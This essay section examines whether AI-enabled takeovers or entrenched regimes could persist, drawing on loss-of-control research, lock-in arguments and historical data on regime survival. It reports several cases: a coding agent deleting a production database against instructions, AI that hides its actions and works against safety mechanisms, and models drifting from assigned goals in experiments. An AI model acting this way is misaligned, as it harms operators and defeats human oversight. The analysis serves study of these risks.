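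The skeptic has a better argument, which is that we can be more confident about some comparisons than others. Someone can be fairly sure that an AI with accidental goals would do worse than people, yet have no idea which of two great powers would do better over a million years. They can then consistently worry about takeover and ignore the contest between the powers. But this argument works only for close comparisons. Predicting that a society able to correct its mistakes will do better than one under a cruel and irremovable ruler seems no harder than predicting that humans will do better than a misaligned AI.

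### What persistence skepticism supports

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophes include dystopias that people survive, but persistence skeptics think that such dystopias fade. *Beyond Existential Risk* therefore concludes that persistence skepticism supports only a narrower principle, Max-PS, which is to maximize the probability that human-originating civilization survives.

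Max-PS gives no reason to work on AI alignment, the problem that Ord ranks highest in *The Precipice*. A civilization run by an AI that humans built would still have originated with humans, even if the AI had killed them all. Under Max-PS, an aligned and a misaligned AI that would survive equally long are equally good, and a misaligned AI that would survive longer is better.

A skeptic could try to avoid this result by aiming for human survival instead. Alignment would then matter, but only if a takeover might kill everyone. But the skeptic would have to explain why it matters to the far future whether people or AI carry on civilization. Any such explanation would involve a lasting effect other than the end of civilization, and the skeptic has denied that there are any.

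Max-PS is left mostly with preventing catastrophes that have no successor, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. The discount for replacements also applies most directly to these cases. A pandemic that killed only humans would leave the other mammals in place, as MacAskill's estimate of more than 50% assumes. *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI* examines the extreme version, the "Existence Neutrality Hypothesis", which holds that little value is lost if humanity never settles space, because others would do so about as well. If the hypothesis is true, preventing extinction by nuclear and biological weapons has much less long-run value than supporters of that work think.

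Anyone who wants to keep both extinction and AI takeover as top priorities therefore has to give up persistence skepticism. MacAskill thinks there are good reasons to give it up anyway. He argues that constant change in the past does not imply constant change in the future, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in a slot. He expects AI and space settlement to remove many of the causes of past change, such as the deaths of rulers. *Beyond Existential Risk* puts the chance of lock-in this century at least as high as the chance of extinction. MacAskill also estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's possible value, with most of that reduction coming from events other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI.

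These estimates assume that AGI is reasonably likely to arrive within our lifetimes and then to speed up technological progress enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, would not accept that assumption. Without it, the long record of fallen regimes is much stronger evidence for the skeptic.

### Losing control and getting it back

Christiano warned of an irreversible loss of control, but the term can also cover a loss that people later reverse. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares two influential definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". An incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database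 despite instructions to change nothing arguably meets only the European definition, because the agent was easy to stop.

Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, distinguish "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain, though perhaps at great cost, from "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction. They plotted the 12 by severity and persistence (how hard it would be to interrupt the harm).

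Their plot is of little use for judging irreversibility, though. Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for both axes, so readers cannot tell a moderate but permanent harm from a severe but brief one. They compare persistence to how hard it is to stop a row of dominoes mid-fall, not how hard it is to stand the fallen ones up again. They also left out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain, which excludes takeovers in which people survive but never regain power.

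According to Sienicki and Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a permanent loss of human control would require humans to lose meaningful influence over civilization's direction and, permanently, every realistic means of restoring it. Failing to recover by a certain date doesn't prove the second condition, so anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain what would keep blocking recovery. Dependence on an AI could block it even if the AI isn't hostile. An organization might have the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off, but be unable to manage without it. Even a successful shutdown may only prevent further damage, without undoing what the system's outputs have already caused.

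They also warn against judging a precaution by the recovery rate alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a recoverable AI catastrophe is 9% and the chance of a permanent one is 1%. If a precaution cuts these to 3% and 0.5%, the share of catastrophes that people recover from falls from 90% to about 86%, even though the risk of a permanent one has halved.

Recovery is easier if people have lost control of only part of what matters to them. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. A city that could no longer direct the AI running its food deliveries would still be in control of feeding its people if it could switch to other suppliers. An AI could also cause so much disruption that humans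 lost control without the AI gaining any. Chin and colleagues think recovery is possible if systems at every level can absorb failures, reset and rebuild.

Regaining control would be much harder if the AI seeks power, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). The paper contrasts this with a passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions because they trust AI or face competition. The five-level warning scale in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, reflects the same concern. According to the institute's *Q&A* about the scale, people can still change course at level 3. That ability may start to break down at level 4, where the AI may be actively hiding what it does and working against safety mechanisms. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work.

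Nobody knows how likely the higher levels are. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarized by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, warns that regaining control of AI could be expensive or even impossible, but notes that some experts find losing control implausible in the first place. Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that very little research addresses what to do once an AI is operating outside human control, and proposes a framework for containing the AI and for preparing infrastructure and institutions in advance.

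The most drastic responses to a rogue AI could do lasting damage. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers three ways to fight an AI that has spread around the world: specialized AI that hunts it down, a shutdown of the global internet, and high-altitude nuclear explosions whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics. All three might not work and could cause great collateral damage. The pulse might stop the AI, but it would destroy equipment that survivors would need for rebuilding.

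## How AI could keep a regime in power indefinitely

A human ruler served by loyal AI would have many of the advantages that could keep a misaligned AI in control after a takeover. Past regimes have fallen partly because rulers died, supporters deserted them or foreign powers defeated them. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove these weaknesses. They think an institution built on AGI could pursue any of a wide variety of aims for at least millions of years, such as enforcing a religion, banning a weapon or doing whatever some group of people would have wanted.

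The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that AGI exists, though it need only match humans. The second is that its makers have solved alignment well enough to give it the aims they intend. The third is that the institution has uncontested military and economic dominance, for instance because most of the world's major powers agreed to set it up.

A regime would need to solve only a relatively easy version of the alignment problem. It would not have to control AI far more capable than people, and it could ban rival systems, so its own could be slow and expensive. Small errors might not matter either, because a ruler might prefer an AI to a long line of human heirs if it mostly shared the ruler's values and never had to hand over power. If nobody solves even this version of the problem, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world, so failure would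 not bring back ordinary politics.

### Storing the aims and enforcing them

The regime first has to record its aims in enough detail to settle cases that its founders never imagined. Written texts do this badly, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds. These could be emulations, which reproduce a particular human brain on a computer, or an AGI that has spent a long time discussing hard cases with the founders. When a new dispute came up, the regime would start the stored mind and ask it.

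Digital error correction would keep the record intact. In its simplest form, the regime keeps several copies and corrects any that differ from the majority. Suppose that each copy of a given bit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping in a year (an invented rate), and that the regime compares the copies annually. With three copies, an error survives only if at least two flip in the same year, a chance of about three in a million. With 21 copies, at least 11 must flip, and the chance is about 3.5 × 10⁻²⁸. A record of 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes, would then have less than a one-in-a-million chance of containing a single error after a million years. Real error-correcting codes need much less space than full copies.

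This arithmetic works only if the copies fail independently. An earthquake could destroy every copy in a building at once, so the regime would also spread copies around the world and replace any it lost. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then wipe out the record. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 this century. At that rate, an institution as fragile as humanity would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. But asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly because their dust could block the sun for years, and AI could keep running through that on nuclear power or stored fuel.

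The next step is to put AI in charge of enforcement, which leaves no soldier or official who might refuse an order. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines a dominant country, company or alliance that wants to keep a constitution forever and gives an AGI the goal of enforcing it. The AGI either runs the country itself or settles disputes for military and police robots, which obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that don't.

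Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could inspect the other's AI closely enough to know it would comply. A country might also bind itself without a partner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of an irrevocable commitment to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would also hurt the country itself.

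### Checking for drift

Error correction keeps stored data the same, but an AI that governs still has to take in new facts and revise its rules of thumb. If its aims are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, some of that learning could change those aims.

Finnveden and colleagues propose that before any important decision, the regime could start a fresh copy of the original AI, which has had no time to drift. The copy would need a briefing, and since a briefing can mislead, the regime could start many copies, give each one the evidence in a different order, and let them debate and vote. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what the constitution means. For routine work, the regime would use AI that it resets often. If a job required long experience, less experienced copies would supervise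 the AI doing it and block anything dangerous.

Experiments with language models have shown drift on a small scale. *Technical Report* (Arike and colleagues, 2025) found that every model tested drifted more from its instructions in long tasks that required it to adapt under pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reused its stock-trading simulation to test newer models. The models were told to maximize profit, while news and messages pressed them to cut emissions instead. They kept to their goal for 30 rounds, but several drifted when they took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. When the researchers changed the written goal partway through another test, two of the models kept pursuing the old one.

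These tests are weak evidence about centuries of rule because they cover a few dozen decisions by models from 2024 and 2025, and because they concern instructions, not the deeper aims that training may give an AI. They do suggest a specific danger for the regime: an AI may follow the precedents it inherits instead of the charter it is supposed to enforce. A new copy that read its predecessors' whole record might pick up their drift from the charter along with the facts.

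The regime might also find that some discovery or argument reliably turns its AI against the original aims. It could then keep the AI from encountering it, forbid whole areas of philosophy or, at the extreme, halt all technological and social change. Finnveden and colleagues point out that even incoherent values could last this way, because nobody would be allowed to examine them. But a regime that stopped technology too early could never leave Earth, where complex life will probably die out in one to two billion years.

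### Suppressing rivals

If loyal AI did all the essential work, the regime would not need its subjects' cooperation, so they could not bring it down by refusing to work. Opponents would have to do active harm, and the regime would need to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival power, or escaping into space to found one there. It might not have to control what people said. Finnveden and colleagues think free discussion would rarely threaten a regime whose enforcers could not be persuaded to turn against it.

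Finnveden and colleagues estimate an upper limit on the cost of surveillance by supposing that one AI watches each person all the time. In 2022, computing power probably equal to at least one human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, or about $88,000 a year per person. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, so one more decade at those rates would bring the cost to between $300 and $15,000 a year per person. They also expect AGI to make society much richer, and they think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

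### Feasible does not mean likely

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storing aims and suppressing rivals solid. They are less certain that an institution could give AI the right aims and prevent drift, though they think it more likely than not that it could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that a regime could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could stagnate if it were willing to give up growth and new technology. They give at least a 20% probability that a society stable for a trillion years is feasible, and they think it more likely than not if aliens are left aside.

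For such a society to exist, somebody would also have to gain dominance, want to fix its aims permanently, and pay for it, so the 20% figure is not the probability that it will exist. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goal they could never change.

They also give reasons why somebody might want to keep a regime in power indefinitely. The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to stamp out the worship of every god but one, and would perhaps have made the change permanent if he had known how. Leaders could also have a more ordinary motive, their own safety. If AI made wars and shifts of power happen many times faster, they would need unusually stable institutions to stay safe for the rest of their lives. Once they had built those institutions, making them last much longer might take little extra effort.

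### Undying rulers, finished technology and secure borders

MacAskill adds several ways a regime could last longer, such as keeping its ruler alive. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind onto a computer in the 1950s, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine might also extend rulers' biological lives. Rulers might alter their own minds too. A zealot, for example, might choose to become incapable of doubt.

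Technological maturity, the point at which a society has discovered essentially every major technology, could help a regime stay in power. New inventions have often shifted power between groups, and after this point few if any major ones would remain. MacAskill expects the pace of change to slow well before then, as fewer discoveries remain to be made. Rulers with advanced AI would also forecast better and lose power less often by mistake.

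A single power that dominated the world would have no foreign rivals to conquer it or to show its people a better way of living. But several powers could also last side by side under defence-dominance, where holding territory is much easier than taking it. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways to overcome it. In space the advantage might last, because star systems are so far apart. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that defenders could surround themselves with clouds of dust, or credibly threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wants. Whoever settled a star system first might keep it indefinitely. Powers could divide up the star systems soon after AGI, since MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

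Defence-dominance protects a country's borders, but a dictator whom no neighbour could invade might still lose power to a rebellion at home. Defence-dominance would also protect a free society just as well as a tyranny.

### From ten years to forever

A regime wouldn't need all these protections at the start. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to make another 20 very likely, then use the 20 to secure 40 more, and so on. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

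If the first period lasts 10 years and each later period is twice as long as the one before, 17 periods add up to about 1.3 million years. Even if the regime is very likely to succeed each time it extends its rule into the next period, the risk of failure accumulates. If every extension has a 10% chance of failing, the regime is more likely than not to fall within 1,300 years and certain to fall eventually. Its chance of completing all 17 periods is 19%. If the risk instead starts at 10% and halves with each extension, the regime has an 81% chance of never falling.

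In both cases the exit rate, the chance per century that a locked-in state ends while civilization continues, keeps falling because the same or a smaller risk is spread over a longer period. But it falls fast enough for permanence only in the second case. The first regime would still do lasting harm. Even if we stop counting after 17 periods, it survives about 270,000 years on average, because the few very long survivals raise the average.

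Finnveden and colleagues give reasons to expect a regime's risk of losing power to fall over time. The regime can spread the effort of becoming stable over many years, and it learns from experience how to make AI more reliable. It can also secure its power first and decide later which values to fix. The point of no return could therefore come before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a dictator who stays in power for 10 years, gains another 20, and reaches AGI during those 20 years.

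The process can also preserve good institutions. MacAskill suggests that if the United States built superintelligence first, and AGI then enforced institutions based on the US Constitution, the country's founders would have shaped the very long-run future in a direction they would have liked.

The first few years of control may not require advanced AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different kinds of government and finds recurring features that help authoritarian control, such as merging large sets of personal data and leaving gaps in oversight. These features appeared in democracies as well as autocracies and did not depend on highly accurate or advanced AI.

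The later extensions are less certain, because the regime's opponents can use the same years to prepare. The explosive technological progress that MacAskill assumes could give a ruler new means of control before anyone else can respond. If AI spreads over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, courts, voters and rival states would have much more time to interrupt the process.

### Concentrating power without a coup

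A small group could also gain control gradually, as Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described in an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours. Anyone who wants to run a large company or invade a country today needs many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. If AI could do all their work, a wealthy group could buy as much labour as its computers could supply. Most other people would lose the ability to strike, which is one of their main ways of putting pressure on those in power.

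Governments might also have less reason to serve their citizens if most of their revenue came from AI companies instead of ordinary taxpayers. Hadshar compares such governments to those funded by oil. By her rough figures, oil provides about 70% of revenue in the Gulf states, where people have little political representation, and about 30% in democratic Norway. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were already strong, which would be encouraging for other democracies, or because it depends much less on oil.

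Voters who rely on AI for news and advice might not notice companies gaining power, particularly if those companies built the AI. In Hadshar's example, the United States still holds elections. Parties use biased AI to help choose their candidates, and voters pick whoever offers the most generous handouts. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, published by 80,000 Hours, describes a fictional company called Apex AI. The company gains three of the nine seats on a government council that oversees AI, and its models advise the other members. When the president proposes to block a merger that would benefit Apex, the council's models predict economic collapse and the proposal is dropped. By 2035 the executives of Apex and its merger partner could seize power openly, but they don't need to. Hadshar doesn't think such an outcome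 is inevitable, because AI may turn out less powerful than she fears, competitors may catch up, and most of today's powerful people would lose out and so have reason to resist.

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs propose three conditions for calling a concentration of power extreme. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power. They must use it to severely disempower a majority of people. The result must become a self-reinforcing order that nobody can "meaningfully" contest or reverse. Because irreversibility is part of the definition, calling a new concentration of power extreme implies a forecast that it will not be reversed. Applying the definition also requires deciding whose ability to contest or reverse the order counts.

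Stead and Hobbs list five ways power could become entrenched. Leaders may no longer need a coalition of generals and officials, and they may no longer need ordinary people to run the economy and serve in the army. A growing lead in AI could leave rivals unable to catch up. Values built into AI could outlast the people who chose them. Finally, a society might become too dependent on AI to switch it off.

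Most of these mechanisms work without a stored constitution or a single ruler with fixed aims. They could permanently exclude the majority from power while oligarchs kept competing and replacing one another. The majority's exclusion would then be more secure than any particular group's hold on power.

### What could still end it

The economist Robin Hanson responds to an earlier version of MacAskill's argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022). He objects that immortality doesn't produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software also changes and decays, though it doesn't age as people do. Hanson doubts that an AI's values would stay neatly separate from the rest of its thinking.

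Finnveden and colleagues do not rely on that separation, and they propose resets and supervision in case it fails. Unlike a city, this regime could bring back its founding council to ask whether it has strayed. Hanson's examples therefore show that long life is not enough for stability, but not that these checks would fail. If they did fail, permanence would be less likely, though more so for the regime's values than for its power, because a government can abandon its founders' ideals and remain impossible to remove.

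Hanson also doubts that any one power could impose its values everywhere. He thinks this would require a single AI to outgrow everyone else very quickly, which he considers unlikely. If he is right, a permanent regime is less likely to arise, but one that did arise would last just as long. MacAskill's later essay relies less on a single AI. A country with a small lead might pull far ahead if AI accelerated its progress, and countries that never achieved dominance could still entrench their own governments.

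Competition might defeat a regime before it became dominant. A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, a forum post summarizing MacAskill's view, argues that those who lock themselves in will lose to those who can still change. This is a good reason to doubt that a rigid regime would beat equally powerful rivals, but a weaker reason to doubt that a dominant regime would last, because it could prevent rivals from becoming its equal.

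No regime on Earth could stop aliens from developing elsewhere. Hanson expects competition from them in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues expect any meeting to be billions of years away, and they think a regime might survive it if defenders had the advantage. Aliens might therefore end the regime's rule, but only after a very long time. This possibility does little to separate entrenched power from extinction, because aliens might also settle a region that humans had left empty.

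The AI might turn on the regime. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. The state cannot threaten an AI into obedience as it can a person, and the AI may act against the regime while mass unemployment makes more citizens discontented. If AI cannot be aligned, a regime cannot rely on it to stay in power. But the ruler's fall would not necessarily return power to the people, who might be ruled by a misaligned AI instead.

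Even a loyal AI might change its behaviour because its concepts changed. Suppose its constitution requires "the consent of the citizens", and most minds are now digital and can copy themselves. The AI has to decide whether a thousand copies of one mind count as a thousand citizens. It could follow every word of the constitution and still reach a result the founders would have rejected. Fresh copies of the original AI would help it notice the problem, but they might have no clear answer either. This weakens the case that a regime could be permanent if it keeps learning. A regime could avoid most of the problem by stagnating, but it would then be unable to leave Earth.

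Chance could have a similar effect. An AI may have good reason to act randomly at times, for instance to keep opponents from predicting it. If its random choices gave the regime a one-in-a-million chance of collapse each year, the regime would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years and almost no chance of lasting ten million. Requiring a majority of AIs to approve any dangerous step would make such accidents much rarer and could delay collapse enormously. But voting protects only against independent mistakes, and exact copies of one AI may share a blind spot that would lead them all to make the same mistake at once.

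The simplest way for such a regime to end is for the ruler to choose to give up power, which requires no failure of the technology. If a ruler who never died had a 1% chance per century of doing so, the regime would have an even chance of ending within about 6,900 years. That is a very long time for the people living under it, but short compared with a million years. The chance may be lower for a dictator who seldom hears opposing arguments, and a ruler could make giving up power impossible by building an AI that ignored any later change of mind.

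Hadshar is skeptical of claims that anything will last forever, and suspects that people who make them lack imagination. She has the same doubt about an AI takeover that leaves people alive, since the AI might later modify itself and change its mind about what to do with them. She thinks extreme concentration of power would be worth preventing even if it lasted only 10 or 100 years.

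## How entrenched regimes have ended and what AI changes

No ruler has yet had AGI, so all the evidence on how regimes end comes from regimes that depended on people. Most of those regimes lasted a few decades at most, which is the best evidence for skeptics who doubt that AI-entrenched power would persist. How far this evidence applies to a regime run by AI depends on why the earlier regimes fell and whether AI would remove those causes.

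### How long autocracies last

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes that held power at some time between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime as the formal and informal rules that determine which group a country's leaders come from and who influences policy, so a regime can outlive its leader. Islamic extremists assassinated the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat, but the same regime continued under Hosni Mubarak, an officer from Sadat's inner circle. When clerics took over from the Shah of Iran in 1979, however, one autocratic regime ended and another began.

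The median regime lasted 14 years. Military regimes and "personalist" ones, in which one person controls policy and appointments, lasted a median of only eight years. About 13% of military regimes fell each year, compared with about 2% of monarchies. In 2010, 54 of the 280 regimes were still in power.

People may go without a say in government for much longer than a single autocratic regime lasts, because more than half of the regimes that fell were followed by another autocracy. By the Polity index, a widely used measure of democracy, the median unbroken period of autocracy was 28 years, twice the median for a single regime.

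Regimes had not been growing steadily more durable before AI. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, which covers more than 2,000 regimes of all kinds from 1789 to 2016, finds that the frequency of breakdowns rose and fell in cycles. Autocracies may not outlast democracies. In *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery*, Chong and Gradstein use data on 202 countries since 1900 and find that autocracy's apparent advantage in durability largely disappears once they account for the historical make-up of the sample.

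### How often democracies have recovered

Democracies that started to decline also offer evidence about reversibility. In a January 2025 policy brief, V-Dem, a University of Gothenburg project that measures democracy worldwide, counts 99 such episodes between 1900 and 2023. Democracy broke down in about 80% of them. In 46% of the 99, it broke down and then returned. In these cases, the decline stopped, on average, within five years of its start.

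Slow recoveries were much rarer. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down had regained its earlier level if the decline lasted more than ten years. V-Dem describes reversal after that point as "close to impossible".

Hungary is a current test of that claim. Viktor Orbán came to power in 2010 and gradually removed the checks on his government. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) classifies the country as an electoral autocracy from 2018 onward, because it still held multiparty elections but no longer met the standard for a democracy. It has fallen further on V-Dem's index of liberal democracy than any other country now in decline. Orbán lost the April 2026 election after 16 years in power. Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won 55.3% of the vote and 141 seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution, according to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a review of the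 election for pro-democracy campaigners.

In September, *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* (Carothers, 2026) found the new government working energetically to rebuild democracy, with occasional stumbles. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (Scheppele, 2026) describes undoing the damage as harder than defeating Orbán. V-Dem's claim concerns a return to the earlier level of democracy, so the election does not refute it. But the election shows that voters could still remove Orbán after 16 years, so his power was never entrenched in the strict sense, though nobody could be sure of that until he lost.

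The worldwide trend is towards autocracy. V-Dem counts 44 countries becoming less democratic in 2025 and 18 becoming more democratic. Twenty-eight of the 44 were democracies when their decline began, and democracy has broken down in 15 of those.

Ten of the 18 improving countries are making what V-Dem calls a U-turn, meaning they began to improve within five years of the end of a decline. Five of the ten, including Brazil and Poland, turned around before democracy broke down. Bolivia, Mauritius and Zambia restored democracy after it broke down, although Zambia has since slipped back. Benin and Thailand are also making U-turns but are still autocracies.

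In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "U-turn" for declines in democracy that lead directly to renewed democratization. When Nord (2025) included declines that began in autocracies, 102 of 198 episodes were U-turns. Because of the five-year limit, a dictatorship that stays stable for 40 years and then collapses doesn't count as one. The figures therefore measure how often countries recover soon after a decline, not how often long-established regimes end.

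### Foreign powers

Finnveden and colleagues list foreign intervention, the deaths of rulers, new technologies or ideas, and rebellion as reasons past states did not last. Foreign intervention is the most obvious. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost the Second World War, and the Aztec empire was about a century old when Spanish conquistadors and their native allies destroyed it.

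Since 1945, foreign powers have seldom ended an autocracy by themselves. Geddes and colleagues list three cases of collapse through foreign occupation: the Dominican Republic in 1965, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. In other cases, foreign troops fought alongside a regime's domestic opponents.

Other countries can also weaken a regime by example. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Japan almost completely gave up guns while it was isolated, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

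Present AI does not remove either kind of foreign influence, and AGI alone would not either, because a regime's rivals could have it too. The regime would also need to dominate the world, join a world government or hold territory that nobody could take. Finnveden and colleagues do not think the absence of a world government so far is strong evidence that one is unlikely, because the technology to run one is recent.

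### Death and succession

Scholars disagree about how much a ruler's death matters. Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. According to 80,000 Hours, he thinks there is an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had found a way to live forever. But in an analysis that Finnveden and colleagues report, Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, estimated that the average dictator would hold power for only about four years longer if people did not age.

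Sandberg's estimate fits the record of how leaders lose office. In one dataset that Geddes and colleagues use, autocratic leaders lasted an average of about seven years before their ouster, so many dictators lose power long before they would die of old age.

Caplan and Sandberg could still both be right, because Caplan's claim about succession concerns what a regime does, while Sandberg's estimate concerns how long a person rules. The Soviet Communist Party stayed in power for decades after Stalin died, but his successors changed many of his policies. An immortal Stalin might have prevented those changes without extending the party's rule.

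Sandberg's figure also depends on how likely dictators were to lose power for reasons other than aging. Suppose a ruler has 30 years left to live and a 5% chance each year of losing power in some other way. Ending aging would raise the expected length of rule from about 16 years to 20, a gain close to Sandberg's estimate. If AI cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, ending aging would raise the expected length from just under 30 years to 1,000. Death from aging had little effect on how long the average dictator ruled because he usually lost power in some other way first, but it might be the only thing that would end the rule of someone whom nobody else could remove.

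Present AI has not ended aging, and it cannot guarantee that an heir will share a ruler's aims. AGI might make heirs unnecessary.

### New technologies and ideas

New technologies have changed which values help a society succeed. Farming led many more people to live close together, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. New technologies have also changed which ideas spread. The printing press, for example, helped Protestantism grow.

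Present AI is a new technology of this kind, so for now it is more likely to add to this source of change than to remove it. AGI might speed up change further, until few major inventions remained to be made. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant regime could be secure before then. If it already controlled most of the world's resources and had as many loyal AI systems as it needed, no invention would plausibly help a powerless group defeat it.

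A regime might still have to give up something it valued. Finnveden and colleagues imagine one that wants to keep power, obey its people and leave their beliefs alone. If a new technology led the people to want a different government, the regime could no longer do all three. A regime that cared only about power would not face this problem.

### Coups, revolts and mistakes

Many regimes have fallen to insiders. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* finds that the most common endings are coups and changes guided by the incumbents. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that popular revolt has become more important since the Cold War. One reason is that military regimes made up 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 but less than 10% when Kendall-Taylor and Frantz were writing.

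Current AI is better suited to stopping revolts than coups. It can help police identify protesters, but people still command the police and operate the cameras, and those people can turn against the ruler. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if AGI took over these jobs, soldiers and security forces could no longer help a rebellion succeed by joining it or standing aside.

Rulers have also lost power through their own errors. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by Mistake*, judges that mistakes by incumbents probably contributed to 67% to 85% of the transitions to democracy he studied. Some, like the French king Louis-Philippe, underestimated the opposition until it was too late to compromise or repress it. Others, like Augusto Pinochet in Chile, overestimated their popularity and lost a vote they had called. Better forecasts could prevent some of these errors, and even present AI may help. But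 Orbán used AI in his campaign and still lost. *Breaking the Spell* judges that the AI content failed to persuade voters, and describes how Magyar turned it into content of his own.

Some rulers give up power by agreement. Geddes and colleagues classify transitions as coerced (by invasion, coup, uprising or insurgency) or non-coerced (through an election or a rule change by insiders). Nearly three-quarters of non-coerced transitions led to democracy, compared with fewer than one in five coerced ones. Personalist dictators seldom negotiate, and they have good reason not to, since 69% of them face exile, prison or death after losing power, compared with 37% of leaders of dominant-party regimes.

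After AGI, a ruler could still choose to step down, but one whose army consisted of AI would be under much less pressure to do so.

### What studies of AI and repression measure

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of whether AI helps an autocracy control its people. It combined records of social unrest in China since the early 2010s with data on AI companies and government purchases. It found that unrest in a place led its government to buy more facial-recognition AI, and that those purchases reduced later unrest there.

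According to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China’s Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*, the study's data include 9,267 instances of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. The companies also gained. MIT News describes a cycle in which the Chinese government's use of AI suppresses dissent and increases the country's capacity for innovation, which could give the government better tools.

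This is good evidence that present AI can make protest less common, but much weaker evidence about whether a regime will last. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949, so the data include no regime collapse and cannot show whether AI made one less likely. The records of unrest also come from a database built on news reports, which could miss unreported protests. Fewer protests may simply mean that opponents are waiting, or that the main danger to the regime now comes from inside the party.

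More recent work leaves the same gap. Neither *From Democracies to Autocracies* nor *Algorithmic A-Legality* measures how long governments that use AI survive.

Even an ideal study of survival could not show that a regime was permanent. Suppose 50 autocracies adopted AI surveillance and none fell for 20 years. Those 1,000 combined years of rule without a collapse would be strong evidence that AI helps regimes survive, but by a standard statistical rule they would exclude only yearly failure rates above about 0.3%. At that rate, a regime would still have about a one-in-four chance of falling within a century.

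### A historical exit rate

If 54 of the 280 autocratic regimes were still in power in 2010, the other 226 had ended. Geddes and colleagues have 4,587 observations, each covering one country for one year, so about 4.9% of regimes ended per year. If that risk stayed constant, half of all regimes would fall within about 14 years, which matches the median they report, and 99.4% would fall within a century.

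The table applies the same method to other figures from their paper.

| What has to end | Chance of ending per year | Exit rate per century |
|---|---|---|
| Any autocratic regime | 4.9% | 99.4% |
| A military regime | about 13% | over 99.99% |
| A monarchy | about 2% | about 87% |
| An unbroken period of autocracy (median 28 years) | about 2.4% | about 92% |

The last row is closest to the concern about entrenched power, since replacing one dictator with another does not give people back control. The estimated chance of lasting a century depends heavily on what counts as an ending. About 0.6% of regimes would survive that long at the overall rate, compared with about 8% of unbroken periods of autocracy.

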